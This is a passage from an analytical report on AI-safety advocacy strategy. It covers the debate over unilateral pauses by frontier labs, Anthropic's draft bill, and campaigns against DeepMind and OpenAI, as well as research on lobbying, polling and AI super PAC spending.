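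None of this proves that the executives had changed sides. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei may be sincere but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when it asked everyone to slow down. It was also about to sell shares to the public. If all the companies slow by the same amount, the leader keeps its lead. Berkowitz suggests that a voluntary slowdown may also have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. A campaign can still use a promise made for selfish reasons, as long as it can check whether the promise is kept.

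### Alexander's case for keeping careful companies in front

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, made the fullest case for treating some companies as allies in *Against SURA*. The initials stand for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". Alexander uses them for the view that a company worried about alignment must stop whatever its rivals do, that worried employees should quit even if they work on safety, and that a worried country should restrict AI alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, sets out the argument before attacking it. In outline it runs:

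1. A worldwide pause would be the best outcome, and people should work for it.
2. It probably won't happen, so many of the futures in which humanity survives are ones in which the race continued.
3. In those futures it matters which company gets to the most dangerous systems first. A careful company with a lead could halt at the brink, spend the lead on alignment, and release its AI just before a reckless rival caught up.
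4. If the careful companies have already stopped and their careful employees have left, nobody can do this.
5. Advocates should therefore work for the pause while keeping those companies strong in case it fails.

Alexander thinks that demanding a company stop unilaterally makes sense only on some combination of four assumptions: that alignment is close to hopeless in a race anyway, that building such a system is wrong whatever the consequences, that racing uses up valuable time, and that resignations raise the alarm. He also believes that the demand makes a worldwide pause less likely.

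Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, gives an economist's version of the third step. Monitoring a model during training and delaying when something looks wrong both cost money. A company can afford to do either only if it has a lead and some market power. If the leaders stopped, the companies behind them would catch up, and they would take more risks because they have less to spare.

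Suppose, using invented numbers, that a worldwide pause has a 20% chance of happening and that humanity has a 90% chance of surviving if it does. Without a pause, suppose the chance of survival is 50% if a careful company is in the lead and 40% if that company has stopped. Keeping the careful company in the race then gives a 58% chance of survival overall. Stopping would do equally well only if it raised the chance of a worldwide pause from 20% to 36%, which is a lot to expect from one company's example. But if a careful leader improves the odds by only two points, from 48% to 50%, a rise to 24% is enough. Much of the disagreement is about the size of that improvement, which nobody has measured.

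### What Irving and Mowshowitz answer

Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks Alexander attacked the weakest version of a pause. In the version that Irving (2026) defends in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, a company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs and perhaps its smaller capability experiments. It defines the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is far easier than writing a definition that every company could accept. Its researchers move to alignment or to improving products, so the company keeps them. If nobody else pauses in response, training resumes.

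This answers much of Alexander's fourth step, because the careful company gives up some time but does not leave the race. Irving also disputes the idea that companies would more readily promise to pause on the condition that others do too. To keep such a promise, a company must judge from ambiguous evidence what its rivals are doing and how they would respond, and companies seldom act on such evidence. A company that pauses first has to assess only itself, but it faces the same difficulty later when it must decide whether the others have followed, because a rival might cancel one training run and quietly begin another.

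Mowshowitz accepts Alexander's strongest point, that people need to prepare for a race that no treaty stops, but he thinks the world as a whole has to do this, not every group in it. One organisation can campaign for companies to stop while another helps them with alignment, and moderate pressure to stop may even help if the race goes on. He also thinks resignations obviously raise the alarm. His best evidence is Coxon's resignation, since the four chiefs spoke within days of it. But it cannot be the only reason they spoke, because AI agents had been hacking companies that summer and Amodei writes that he had been changing his mind for months.

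The dispute grew more personal at the end of November. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that anyone who believes they are the good side has the same reason to speed up, so the plan works equally well for bad people. Buterin had admired Alexander since his teens for arguing against methods with that flaw. Alexander replied that he prefers a pause that includes governments, and failing that a pause among the careful companies. He said he would refuse to ask the better side to surrender only if both failed, and compared such a request to asking good people to desert the Ukrainian army because war is evil.

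Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, instead describes a company that works on AI safety, finds that a rival is building a doomsday device, and starts building one too because its own people are more upstanding. In Alexander's soldier analogy, Ukraine's weapons do not threaten to kill everyone if Ukraine wins, whereas the careful company's AI might. The two analogies therefore mostly restate the disagreement about how much a careful leader improves the odds.

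### What would show either side wrong

The two sides do make some predictions that events could contradict.

| Event | What Alexander expects | What Irving or Mowshowitz expects | What would count against each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A careful company stops alone | Rivals carry on and take the lead | Rivals may follow; if not, the company resumes | Against Alexander: a rival pauses in response. Against Irving: nobody follows, and the company cannot recover |
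| A careful company stays in front | It can spend its lead on alignment | Its progress also leaves everyone less time | Against Alexander: it has no lead left, or will not spend it. Against Mowshowitz: the lead buys a long halt |
| Worried staff resign | The company becomes less careful | The public and politicians take notice | Against Alexander: the company adds safeguards. Against Mowshowitz: attention fades and safety work suffers |

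Anthropic's delay is a small early test of the first two rows. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks very substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead was three months, it has chosen to use up almost half of it. That supports Alexander's belief that a careful company will use a lead for safety. But the delay also resembles what Irving asked for, since Anthropic acted alone, on its own definition, and gave some of its researchers safety work. Anthropic set no condition for its rivals to meet, so if they carry on as before, that will not show that Irving's proposal fails.

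In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) predicts that Anthropic will have less than a month's lead when it most needs one. All of Alexander's third step would then have to fit into a few weeks. Nobody can observe the decisive case until a company has built a system that it thinks it can barely control, and by then a campaign would have little time to revise its stakeholder map.

### Anthropic's draft bill

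Anthropic's AI bill is an earlier test of how far such an ally will go. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October, after Anthropic had been circulating it in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic then called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

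In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes the draft as a variation on Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, and in some ways a stronger bill. He still wasn't sure it was better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had been on Anthropic's side over SB 53, included the draft in a list of nine complaints about the company. Several were about its growth, such as deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Others were about its promises. Anthropic's responsible scaling policy sets out the safeguards it should have before it trains or releases more capable models. The third version dropped the company's commitment to slow or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risks.

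Amodei wrote in reply that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size did not face harsh criticism almost every day, and he agreed that it could have handled the draft better. But he defended the new policy as necessary flexibility. He said Anthropic had argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed, delayed its Mythos model, clashed with the Pentagon, and refused to sell to companies based in China. He said all of these had cost it money, and in his view they far outweighed Calvin's list.

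Both lists can be accurate. SB 53 requires Anthropic to publish the kind of safety plan it already had, so supporting the law exposed it more to political attack than to new duties. A law that lets an official stop a release could keep one of its products off the market. Anthropic also has an honest reason to want a judge involved, because officials abruptly made it withdraw two models in June. A campaign that wants officials to be able to act on weaker evidence will still have to bargain against Anthropic over that clause, even if the two worked well together in California.

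The change in the scaling policy is a bigger problem for Alexander than the draft is. His plan needs a company that will halt at the right moment, and Anthropic has withdrawn its written promise to do so. It then delayed a training run without having promised to. Advocates who rely on the company now depend on its executives' judgement, which they cannot check in advance.

### Who has power over a company's chief

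An advocate who gives up on persuading Amodei or Altman can treat them as primary targets and look for people who have power over them.

**Staff** probably have the most leverage over AI companies, because few people can do their jobs and rivals are eager to hire them. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. But they were acting to restore a chief executive, and many of them stood to gain from a share sale that his dismissal had put at risk. Google employees got a policy changed in 2018, when thousands signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and published a pledge not to build AI for weapons, which it dropped in 2025.

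A campaign can influence staff through argument, friendships and offers of other work, and SB 53 now protects some of those who report catastrophic risks. The campaign must also decide whether to ask staff to leave. A researcher can resign only once, and then loses access to information about what the company is doing. Hubinger's reply to Coxon was persuasive largely because Hubinger still worked there. If everybody who agreed with Coxon had already left, the company could have dismissed the warning more easily.

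**Investors** can withhold money, but mostly they want growth. Anthropic has filed to sell its shares to the public and, Karpf notes, has put its potential market at $30 trillion. Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. Shareholders have little formal power at some companies. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so a resolution he opposed would fail even if every other investor supported it. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company has the right to choose most of the board, so the trustees are a more promising secondary target than the shareholders.

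**Customers** can leave easily, especially businesses that already use several companies' models. A large customer may use that power against safety, as the federal government did when Trump told agencies to drop Anthropic after its quarrel with the Pentagon. A hospital group or city government could instead buy only from companies that admit outside evaluators. Its managers would need a reason to risk getting a worse product, and their own patients or voters are better placed than a national campaign to give them one.

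**Courts and attorneys general**, unlike the others, can order a company to act, but they need a law that the company may have broken. A campaign concerned about superintelligence therefore has to raise a legal question about consumer protection, negligence or the duties of a charity.

### Sixty parliamentarians write to Demis Hassabis

PauseAI's campaign against Google DeepMind had no such legal power behind it. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Google and other companies had promised governments that they would assess their models for severe risks and be open about how they did it. On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an "experimental" model without a safety report. A short report appeared about three weeks later and a fuller one at the end of April.

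PauseAI accused the company of breaking its word. In June some 60 people protested outside DeepMind's London offices, where they staged a mock trial. In August PauseAI published the open letter to Hassabis, and about 60 parliamentarians from several parties signed it, among them the former defence secretary Des Browne. It asked DeepMind to do three things:

- say when it counts a model as deployed;
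- commit to a date for publishing safety evaluations whenever it releases a model;
- name the government bodies and independent groups that test its models, with the dates of testing.

The demand was modest and targeted a specific person, Hassabis, as the strategy chart requires. He could grant most of it without legislation, but the signers could do little to pressure him except embarrass him. Google answered that it was keeping its commitments. It told Time magazine that Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the model, but had received it only after the March release. That answered part of the third request and supported the complaint.

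When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it also published a safety document that named the institute and several private firms among those that had early access to the model or assessed it. This was close to what PauseAI had asked for in the letter, but PauseAI cannot confidently claim much of the credit. In September, California had passed SB 53, which made such reports mandatory from January, and Google had signed a European code of practice that summer. Either might have been enough to prompt the document. A rule Google set for itself would be better evidence of the letter's effect, and Google does not seem to have adopted the definition or timetable that PauseAI asked for.

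The campaign helped PauseAI more than it informed the public about Gemini. It gave volunteers a specific request to make of their MPs, and it got 60 politicians to sign a complaint about a particular company, which is harder than getting them to agree that AI is dangerous.

### Two attorneys general and OpenAI

The fight over OpenAI's structure changed more. OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity that promised to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, and later set up a company under the charity's control to raise money. In December 2024 it announced a plan to turn this company into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose along with profit. The charity would have held shares in the new corporation but lost control of it.

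A charity cannot dispose of its assets as it likes. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, can go to court to protect charitable assets. Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta therefore had the power to block the plan. Two groups of critics worked on them:

- A coalition of California foundations, unions and community organisations, which grew to more than 60 members, wanted the state to protect the value of the charity's assets for the public.
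- An open letter called *Not For Private Gain* asked the officials to keep the charity in charge. Its signers included former OpenAI employees, law professors and AI scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton.

Neither the first group nor the attorneys general needed to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. The attorneys general only had to consider whether a charity was giving away something it held for the public. Both are elected, and the coalition's members had voters in one of the two states.

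In May 2025, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the charity's control. It said it decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. That explanation is believable because the attorneys general had the power to stop the plan, though OpenAI might also have preferred to credit public officials rather than Musk's lawsuit. Even a long investigation could have done serious damage, because some of OpenAI's planned investment depended on finishing the restructuring by the end of the year.

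The officials let the restructuring go ahead that October, with conditions. The charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security questions, directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests. The Foundation's safety committee can require changes to a model or halt its release. OpenAI also promised to notify the attorneys general of important changes.

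The critics also lost a good deal. The Foundation ended up with about 26% of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft, and OpenAI abolished the cap on investors' profits. Almost all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they would be supervising themselves. Public Citizen and other critics thought the Foundation's control meant little on those terms. The committee's power to halt a release is greater than any that American law gave a public official at the time, but it matters only if the committee's members will use it against colleagues.

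Neither campaign slowed the training of a model. OpenAI's critics got further than PauseAI mainly because two named officials could stop something the company badly wanted. In McAlevey's terms, the officials could threaten a disruption cost of billions of dollars and offer a way to avoid it that left most of the deal intact. Few other AI companies can be pressured this way, because few began as charities.

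### Sorting companies by demand

A campaign could instead classify companies separately for each thing it asks. Anthropic would then appear in several places.

| Demand | What Anthropic did | Its place on the map |
|---|---|---|
| Publish safety plans | Supported SB 53 | Ally |
| Admit outside evaluators | Promised to do so | Ally on a law for all companies; target until it keeps the promise |
| Let the government block a dangerous model | Drafted a bill that sets a high bar | Ally on the principle; opponent on a lower bar |
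| Leave states free to go further | Drafted a bill that overrides some state laws, then promised to rewrite it | Opponent, unless the new wording changes this |
| Stop training and see whether others follow | Delayed one run by at least six weeks | Target |

Classifying companies by demand settles many practical questions. PauseAI can protest against Anthropic's next training run while Encode works with Anthropic's lobbyists on a disclosure law, and neither group has to decide whether the company is good. A campaign can question Altman about his promise on evaluators and the date attached to it. The classification can also change when a company's position does, as when OpenAI went from opposing SB 1047 to supporting the law in Illinois.

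Charting each demand separately doesn't settle the dispute over *Against SURA*, which is about how work on one demand affects another. Engineers who join Anthropic because of its record on SB 53 also help to build its next model. Legislators who learned to trust its advice on disclosure may trust its draft on preemption. Alexander could reply that a campaign that drives engineers away from Anthropic over its training runs also weakens the company that was asking for outside evaluators. Separate charts leave out these connections, so somebody in the campaign still has to weigh them.

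Calvin's exchange with Amodei suggests that a campaign can attack an ally on one demand without losing its support on others. Amodei thanked him for the criticism and conceded part of it in public. A company that wants a reputation for safety has reason to answer its critics, which gives safety groups some power over Anthropic that they don't have over Nvidia.

### What company money does to the map

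A group that relies on a company for money will find it harder to list that company's chief executive as a target, even if nobody tells it not to. The staff know which campaigns could lose them next year's grant, and may come to believe that those campaigns would not have worked anyway. Opponents can also use the money to discredit the group, as with Anthropic's gift to Public First Action.

Advocacy groups can also receive AI companies' money indirectly. Jaan Tallinn, who has funded many AI-safety organisations, led Anthropic's first large round of investment in 2021. The company's founders have pledged to give away most of their wealth, and many employees own shares and support similar causes. Anthropic has also put 5% of its stock towards a public benefit fund. Once its shares trade publicly, much of the money available for AI safety may rise and fall with Anthropic's share price, and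 a campaign that slowed the company could reduce its own funding even if it had never taken a grant from Anthropic.

Such donors may be willing to fund criticism. Outsiders can check a group's record more easily than a donor's promise. A group that takes money from Anthropic's shareholders and opposes the company's draft bill has shown some independence. If it criticises only OpenAI and Meta, it hasn't shown that independence, although it may honestly think those companies are worse.

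Disclosure helps readers make the same allowance for arguments. Decker's defence of *Against SURA* opens with a notice that Mechanize, a company that was recruiting software engineers, had sponsored the post. The sponsorship doesn't weaken the argument about leads and market power, but it gives readers a reason to ask how the argument would look to somebody whose sponsor wanted the race to stop.

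## Whether officials respond to public concern

ControlAI and PauseAI disagree partly about whether politicians respond to what voters think about AI. If politicians don't know voters' views, or know and ignore them, PauseAI's organisers are wasting their time, and a campaign should go straight to the politicians. If politicians do respond, briefing them without voter support is the weaker method. The answer also affects how useful an ally is, because a union or a church has members in a politician's district as well as lobbyists.

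Public opinion can fail to influence a decision because politicians never learn what voters think, or because they learn it and do something else. Political scientists have studied both problems with field experiments, in which they randomly assign politicians to different treatments and compare how the politicians act. Most of these experiments took place in American state legislatures.

### Phone calls in Michigan

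In 2011 a group of Michigan health organisations campaigned for a law requiring every public school to have an anti-bullying policy. Daniel Bergan and Rick Cole of Michigan State University turned part of the campaign into an experiment, described in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan 2015). They randomly assigned state legislators to receive no calls, or about 22, 33 or 65. A consulting firm rang voters, read them a short description of the bill, and connected those who agreed to help directly to their own legislator's office.

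Legislators in the groups that received calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. If all 148 members of the legislature had received calls, that would be about 17 more votes. Sixty-five calls had no more effect than 22. Bergan suspects that state legislators hear so little from voters about most bills that even a few calls stand out.

*Writing Your Representatives*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that reviews this research for people who care about AI safety, also describes an earlier experiment by Bergan in New Hampshire. Legislators there received an average of three emails each, and support for the bill rose by 20 points. A New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people, which may explain why so few emails had an effect. Each experiment covered one bill in one state, and small studies that find an effect tend to overstate it.

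### What politicians think voters want

Daniel Butler and David Nickerson (2011) gave legislators information instead of pressure. Before a 2008 special session in New Mexico, they surveyed 10,690 residents about the governor's spending proposals. They then sent a randomly chosen half of the legislature the results for their own districts. Those legislators became much more likely to vote as their constituents wanted, so at least some of them had been voting against their constituents' wishes because they did not know what those wishes were.

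The true effect could be larger, because legislators may have passed the figures to colleagues in the other half. *Information Spillovers* (Coppock, 2014) allowed for this and estimated a total effect nearly twice as large. But Coppock later published a correction because of a coding error, so that estimate is not safe to rely on.

Politicians often misjudge their voters' opinions. *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2018) drew on surveys from 2012 and 2014 in which 3,765 state-level politicians estimated their constituents' opinions on nine issues. Politicians of both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies. In an earlier version of the study, quoted by Washington Monthly, conservative politicians were wrong by more than 20 points and liberal politicians by several. Running for office did not seem to correct these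 errors.

Researchers interviewed in the Niskanen Center's *Elites misperceive the public* found less sign of a general conservative bias. In their data, influential people mostly assumed that the public agreed with them. If that is the usual mistake, a legislator who isn't worried about AI will tend to assume that voters aren't either, and might learn otherwise from a poll of the district.

### Donors and lobbyists

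Access is easier to measure than influence. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) describes an experiment in which a political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members who lived in the district. These members had all donated to campaigns, but the organisation told only some of the offices, chosen at random. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when their office knew the members were donors.

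Few visitors met the member of Congress or the chief of staff, whether or not they were identified as donors. Among offices that thought they were meeting ordinary constituents, only 2.4% offered a meeting with either, Election Law Blog reports, so the comparison rests on a handful of meetings. The donors were not rich or well known, and Kalla and Broockman point out that big donors could presumably get meetings far more easily. The researchers cannot tell whether the offices wanted money or expected donors to be better informed and more likely to vote, according to ThinkProgress' *Campaign donations buy politicians, according to science*.

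Donors may not have this advantage everywhere. Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, sent public records requests to local governments in five states and found no evidence that officials treated donors better. But local governments are legally required to answer such requests, and clerks often handle them, whereas members of Congress can choose whom to meet.

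The experiments closest to ControlAI's method are discouraging for it. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments conducted with real lobbyists between 2016 and 2018. In a Southern state, a disabled veteran who knew many legislators briefed them in their offices on bills to help veterans. Legislators cosponsored a bill 16.3% of the time without a briefing and 13.5% of the time after one from the veteran. Other legislators, who got the same information from a non-partisan employee of the legislature, did so 26.7% of the time.

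Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust their own staff more than an advocate, but the evidence is weaker than the raw percentages suggest. By chance, the employee had briefed members on two bills that were already popular. After the researchers adjusted for differences between bills, the employee's effect fell to four points, with a standard error of 3.1, so it could be due to chance. The adjusted estimate for the veteran was slightly below zero, though the data are also consistent with a benefit of up to about three points. The conclusion depends more on an earlier experiment in the same legislature, where an employee's briefings raised cosponsorship by about five points.

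The other three experiments took place in a Northern state, with about 200 legislators in each. Lobbyists for colleges emailed research on student aid or building grants and asked legislators to support the funding on Twitter. Almost none did, whether or not they had received the research. These trials provide little evidence about in-person meetings. Politicians can delete an email, and a tweet about a budget item is an unusual request.

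Camp and colleagues also cite a 2020 experiment by Yan that compared the two methods more directly. A phone call from an interest group's employee did not make state legislators more likely to support the group's bill, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did.

### What carries over to AI

The Michigan result should apply best to an obscure state bill on AI transparency. Bergan warns that anti-bullying was not a prominent issue and that the parties had not taken clear positions on it, and expects calls to have less effect on issues where parties have done so. Utah's HB 286 might have suited a phone campaign in its first weeks, before the White House memo. After the memo, a Republican senator would have had to defy the president to do what 22 callers asked.

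Getting noticed is harder in Congress. According to *Writing Your Representatives*, a congressional office received 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week in 2013 and now receives perhaps 3,000. The petition asking Lori Trahan to reject preemption had about 3,800 signatures, not much more than the number of messages an office receives in an ordinary week.

The post also estimates how many messages it would take to change the outcome of one vote:

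| Legislature | Middle estimate | Range the author considers 90% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 17,000 | 6,200 to 130,000 |
| US Congress | 2.2 million | 810,000 to 17 million |

Nobody has run the experiment in Congress, so the estimate for Congress depends mostly on an assumption. It comes from scaling up the state results by population and then doubling them because Congress gets more attention.

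The New Mexico result could carry over well to AI if legislators know even less about public opinion on AI than on spending. An aide in Australia had never heard a voter mention AI, which suggests that some legislators do know less about it. But people have had less time to form views on AI than on taxes, and their answers may change with the wording of the question. A legislator who dislikes the result of a district poll will find it easy to blame the wording.

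It is less clear what the lobbying experiments mean for ControlAI. Veterans' benefits were a familiar subject, and the bills had already been written. Explaining superintelligence to someone who has never heard of it provides much more new information. Almost no lawmaker would have signed ControlAI's statement without being asked, so the briefings do produce signatures. The experiments raise doubts about whether the same lawmakers will then support a particular bill. Camp and colleagues suggest that lobbyists may have more influence while legislators are still drafting. ControlAI drafted Alex Sobel's bill itself, a method no experiment has tested.

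The donor experiment probably applies most easily to AI safety, because it measured who got a meeting rather than what happened in it. A safety campaign could ask supporters who are donors to say so when they request a meeting, though its opponents can do the same with far larger sums.

### Support without salience

Americans want more control of AI. In an Ipsos poll summarised by AI Directory, more than 60% of both Republicans and Democrats agreed that the government should regulate AI for economic stability and public safety, and similar majorities thought development should slow down. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* cites a poll in which 26% of voters viewed AI positively, and reports that Republicans and Democrats were almost equally likely to be more concerned than excited about AI.

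None of this tells a politician whether anyone will change their vote over it. That depends on salience, meaning how much an issue weighs with a voter. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, breaks down the 56% of voters in the NBC exit poll who called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor: 23% said crucial and 33% said major. Many more voters gave the same answers about other issues:

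- government corruption, 90%;
- the cost of living, 89%;
- the war in Iran, 74%;
- immigration enforcement, 73%.

A voter could call every item on the list a major factor, so the 56% figure does not mean that AI decided most people's votes. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) likewise reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but not the most important issue.

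In a survey of 1,952 registered voters that OpenAI paid for, the polling firm TrueDot showed how much question wording matters. It asked a random half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. In that half, 33% said they had been influenced. Lundry suggests that people give an issue some credit when the question assumes it mattered. OpenAI had an interest in a low number, but the random split makes the 24-point gap hard to dismiss.

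The figures fall much further when people have to choose one issue.

| Poll | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor | 56% |
| AP Voter Poll | AI data centres were crucial | About 25% |
| TrueDot, late October | Data centres were the most important issue in their vote | 3% |
| NBC, October | AI data centres were the country's most important issue | 3% |
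| Cygnal, after the election | AI drove their vote | 1% |

For comparison, about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue, and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026).

Cygnal, a Republican firm, also asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on after winning. Voters ranked AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug makers (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Together, the two answers suggest that regulating AI will please many people, but that doing nothing will lose a politician few votes. That helps a campaign find sponsors for a bill but gives it little leverage over an unwilling committee chair.

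Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues that the low figures are misleading. Hardly anyone would have named data centres as the top issue in 2024, so 3% is a sharp rise. Voters' main fear about data centres is higher electricity prices, so some of the anger shows up in polls as concern about the cost of living. Candidates of both parties had also turned against data centres, so voters had little choice on the issue. These are good reasons to think that data centres mattered in the election, but not that AI safety did.

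When TrueDot asked what concerned people about data centres, more respondents likewise chose higher electricity bills (23%) than harms from AI (15%). Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* calls data centres a "convenient proxy" for larger arguments about the future, including those about billionaires and inequality. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in several states, told a Newsweek panel that voters felt the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control, and were not angry about any one thing AI had done. Almost any campaign, including one for AI safety, could appeal to that feeling.

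None of these polls measured how much the risk of human extinction affected people's votes. In TrueDot's survey, 28% said the feeling that politicians weren't listening had affected their vote, while 23% said data centres themselves had.

### What ControlAI's emails achieved

ControlAI briefs politicians itself and also asks supporters to write to them, so it has figures for both of the disputed methods. About a quarter of the more than 200,000 people on its mailing list are British, and these subscribers have sent over 10,000 emails. lgonza and a co-author estimate that the emails alone produced about 5 to 10 of the 125 signatures on ControlAI's UK statement. That is about 4% to 8% of the signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails.

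About half of the uncommitted politicians who met ControlAI's staff signed, so a meeting looks hundreds of times as effective as an email, but it also takes far more work. If sending a prepared email takes two minutes, as *Writing Your Representatives* assumes, supporters spent between 33 and 67 hours on each signature won by email. ControlAI had about three people working on Parliament for 16 months, or roughly 65 hours for each of the remaining signatures. On these rough figures, the two methods took about the same time per signature, though the supporters were unpaid.

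The emails had much less effect than the Michigan phone calls, where 22 calls to a state House member raised support by about 12 points. If spread evenly over the House of Commons, 10,000 emails would come to about 15 per MP, and an MP represents roughly as many people as a Michigan House member. Yet even if every politician who signed because of the emails was an MP, they would make up at most 1.5% of the Commons.

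Several differences could explain the gap. Michigan's legislators only had to vote for a popular pending measure, while ControlAI wanted MPs to sign a warning about extinction. A phone call also signals more commitment than a prepared email. ControlAI had no control group, so its figure is an estimate of which signatures came from emails alone. It excludes any MP who agreed to a meeting because of the emails and signed afterwards, although PauseAI would expect emails and meetings to work together in this way.

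### What each kind of official seems to notice

State legislators seem to notice calls from even a small number of real constituents, at least on bills that nobody else is calling about. They also respond to figures for their own district. A campaign with a few dozen volunteers in the right districts could plausibly affect a vote.

**Members of Congress** get too much mail to notice a few dozen messages. In a 2011 survey by the Congressional Management Foundation, cited in *Writing Your Representatives*, their senior staff said they gave most weight to visits from constituents, then to individually written messages, then to lobbyists, and least to form letters. Staff have an obvious reason to flatter constituents in such a survey, and the donor experiment shows that some visitors get better access than others. The Society Pages, a sociology site, summarises research suggesting that contact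 works best when it is unusual, collective and tied to the politician's chances of re-election. For a safety group, 20 voters who ask for a meeting will therefore probably have more influence than 1,000 who submit an online form letter.

**British backbenchers** respond to a briefing if all they have to do is sign something. The emails persuaded very few of them. Nobody has tested what happens when a local group and someone giving a briefing both approach the same MP.

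**Governors** seem to notice a shift in the whole electorate more than messages about one bill. Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 despite more than 4,000 calls. But Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, from opposite parties, both became more sceptical of data centres as the 2026 election approached. Mamo read this as a response to public resistance, though he admitted he had not seen their private polls. The Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia also ran on hard-line positions on data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). These positions on data centres were about buildings and electricity bills, and no governor is known to have changed position because voters feared losing control of AI.

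**Presidents, prime ministers and their cabinets** are the officials whose response to public concern is hardest to judge. Levy (2026) reported in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* that President Trump defended the industry as opposition to data centres spread in the summer. Trump cannot run again, and his decisions on frontier models followed calls from company chiefs and warnings from security officials. Andy Burnham, who must face voters, credited scientists, companies and other leaders for his change of position on AI. Researchers can compare dozens of state legislators who got phone calls with dozens who did not, but they have only one president and one prime minister to study at a time.

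## Whether election spending changes what politicians do

More than half of voters in the 2026 exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, though very few people in other polls named data centres as the most important issue. Politicians may also fear AI donors' election spending, or hope to benefit from it. A super PAC can run advertisements against a legislator who sponsored an AI bill and never mention AI in them. Such spending could change policy in three ways, and each would leave different evidence.

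| How the money could work | What the evidence would show |
|---|---|
| Replacement: someone else takes the seat | Candidates win close races they would otherwise have lost, and disagree about AI with the people they beat |
| Reward and punishment: the same official acts differently | Officials vote differently on AI after a group helps or attacks them |
| Deterrence: other politicians avoid the subject | Fewer politicians sponsor AI bills or talk about AI after watching an attack on a colleague |

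It is too early to look for rewards and punishments in Congress, because the members elected in November do not take their seats until January. Even then, the evidence will be hard to interpret because super PACs mostly support candidates who already agree with them. A vote in a super PAC's favor next year would not prove that the money changed anyone's mind.

### Three camps and their donors

**Leading the Future** launched in August 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation and one national set of rules. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of a16z, gave it $25 million each, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million between them. It spends on Democrats through an arm called Think Big and on Republicans through American Mission.

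**Public First** began some months later to counter it. Gage reports that Anthropic has given $40 million to the network's non-profit, Public First Action, and that Anthropic's chief executive and some of its researchers have given to the network's super PACs. Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, and Defending Our Values supports Republicans. Other groups often spend on the same side, including You Can Push Back, which the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen founded.

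**The populist groups** mostly try to defeat candidates. Guardrails Alliance gets money from AI-industry employees and from unions of teachers and professors. Tomorrow Together is led by Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy. Both want to make AI-industry money embarrassing for any politician it helps. Gage lists no separate Democratic and Republican arms for either group.

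Having an arm for each party lets a network tell different voters opposite things. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. Think Big praised Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, because he "fought back against MAGA", while an advertisement for Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, called him a "MAGA warrior". American Mission paid for the Gober advertisement and spent about $372,000 airing it, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. The advertisement never mentioned AI explicitly, and came closest when it praised Gober's support for investment in technology to "defeat China".

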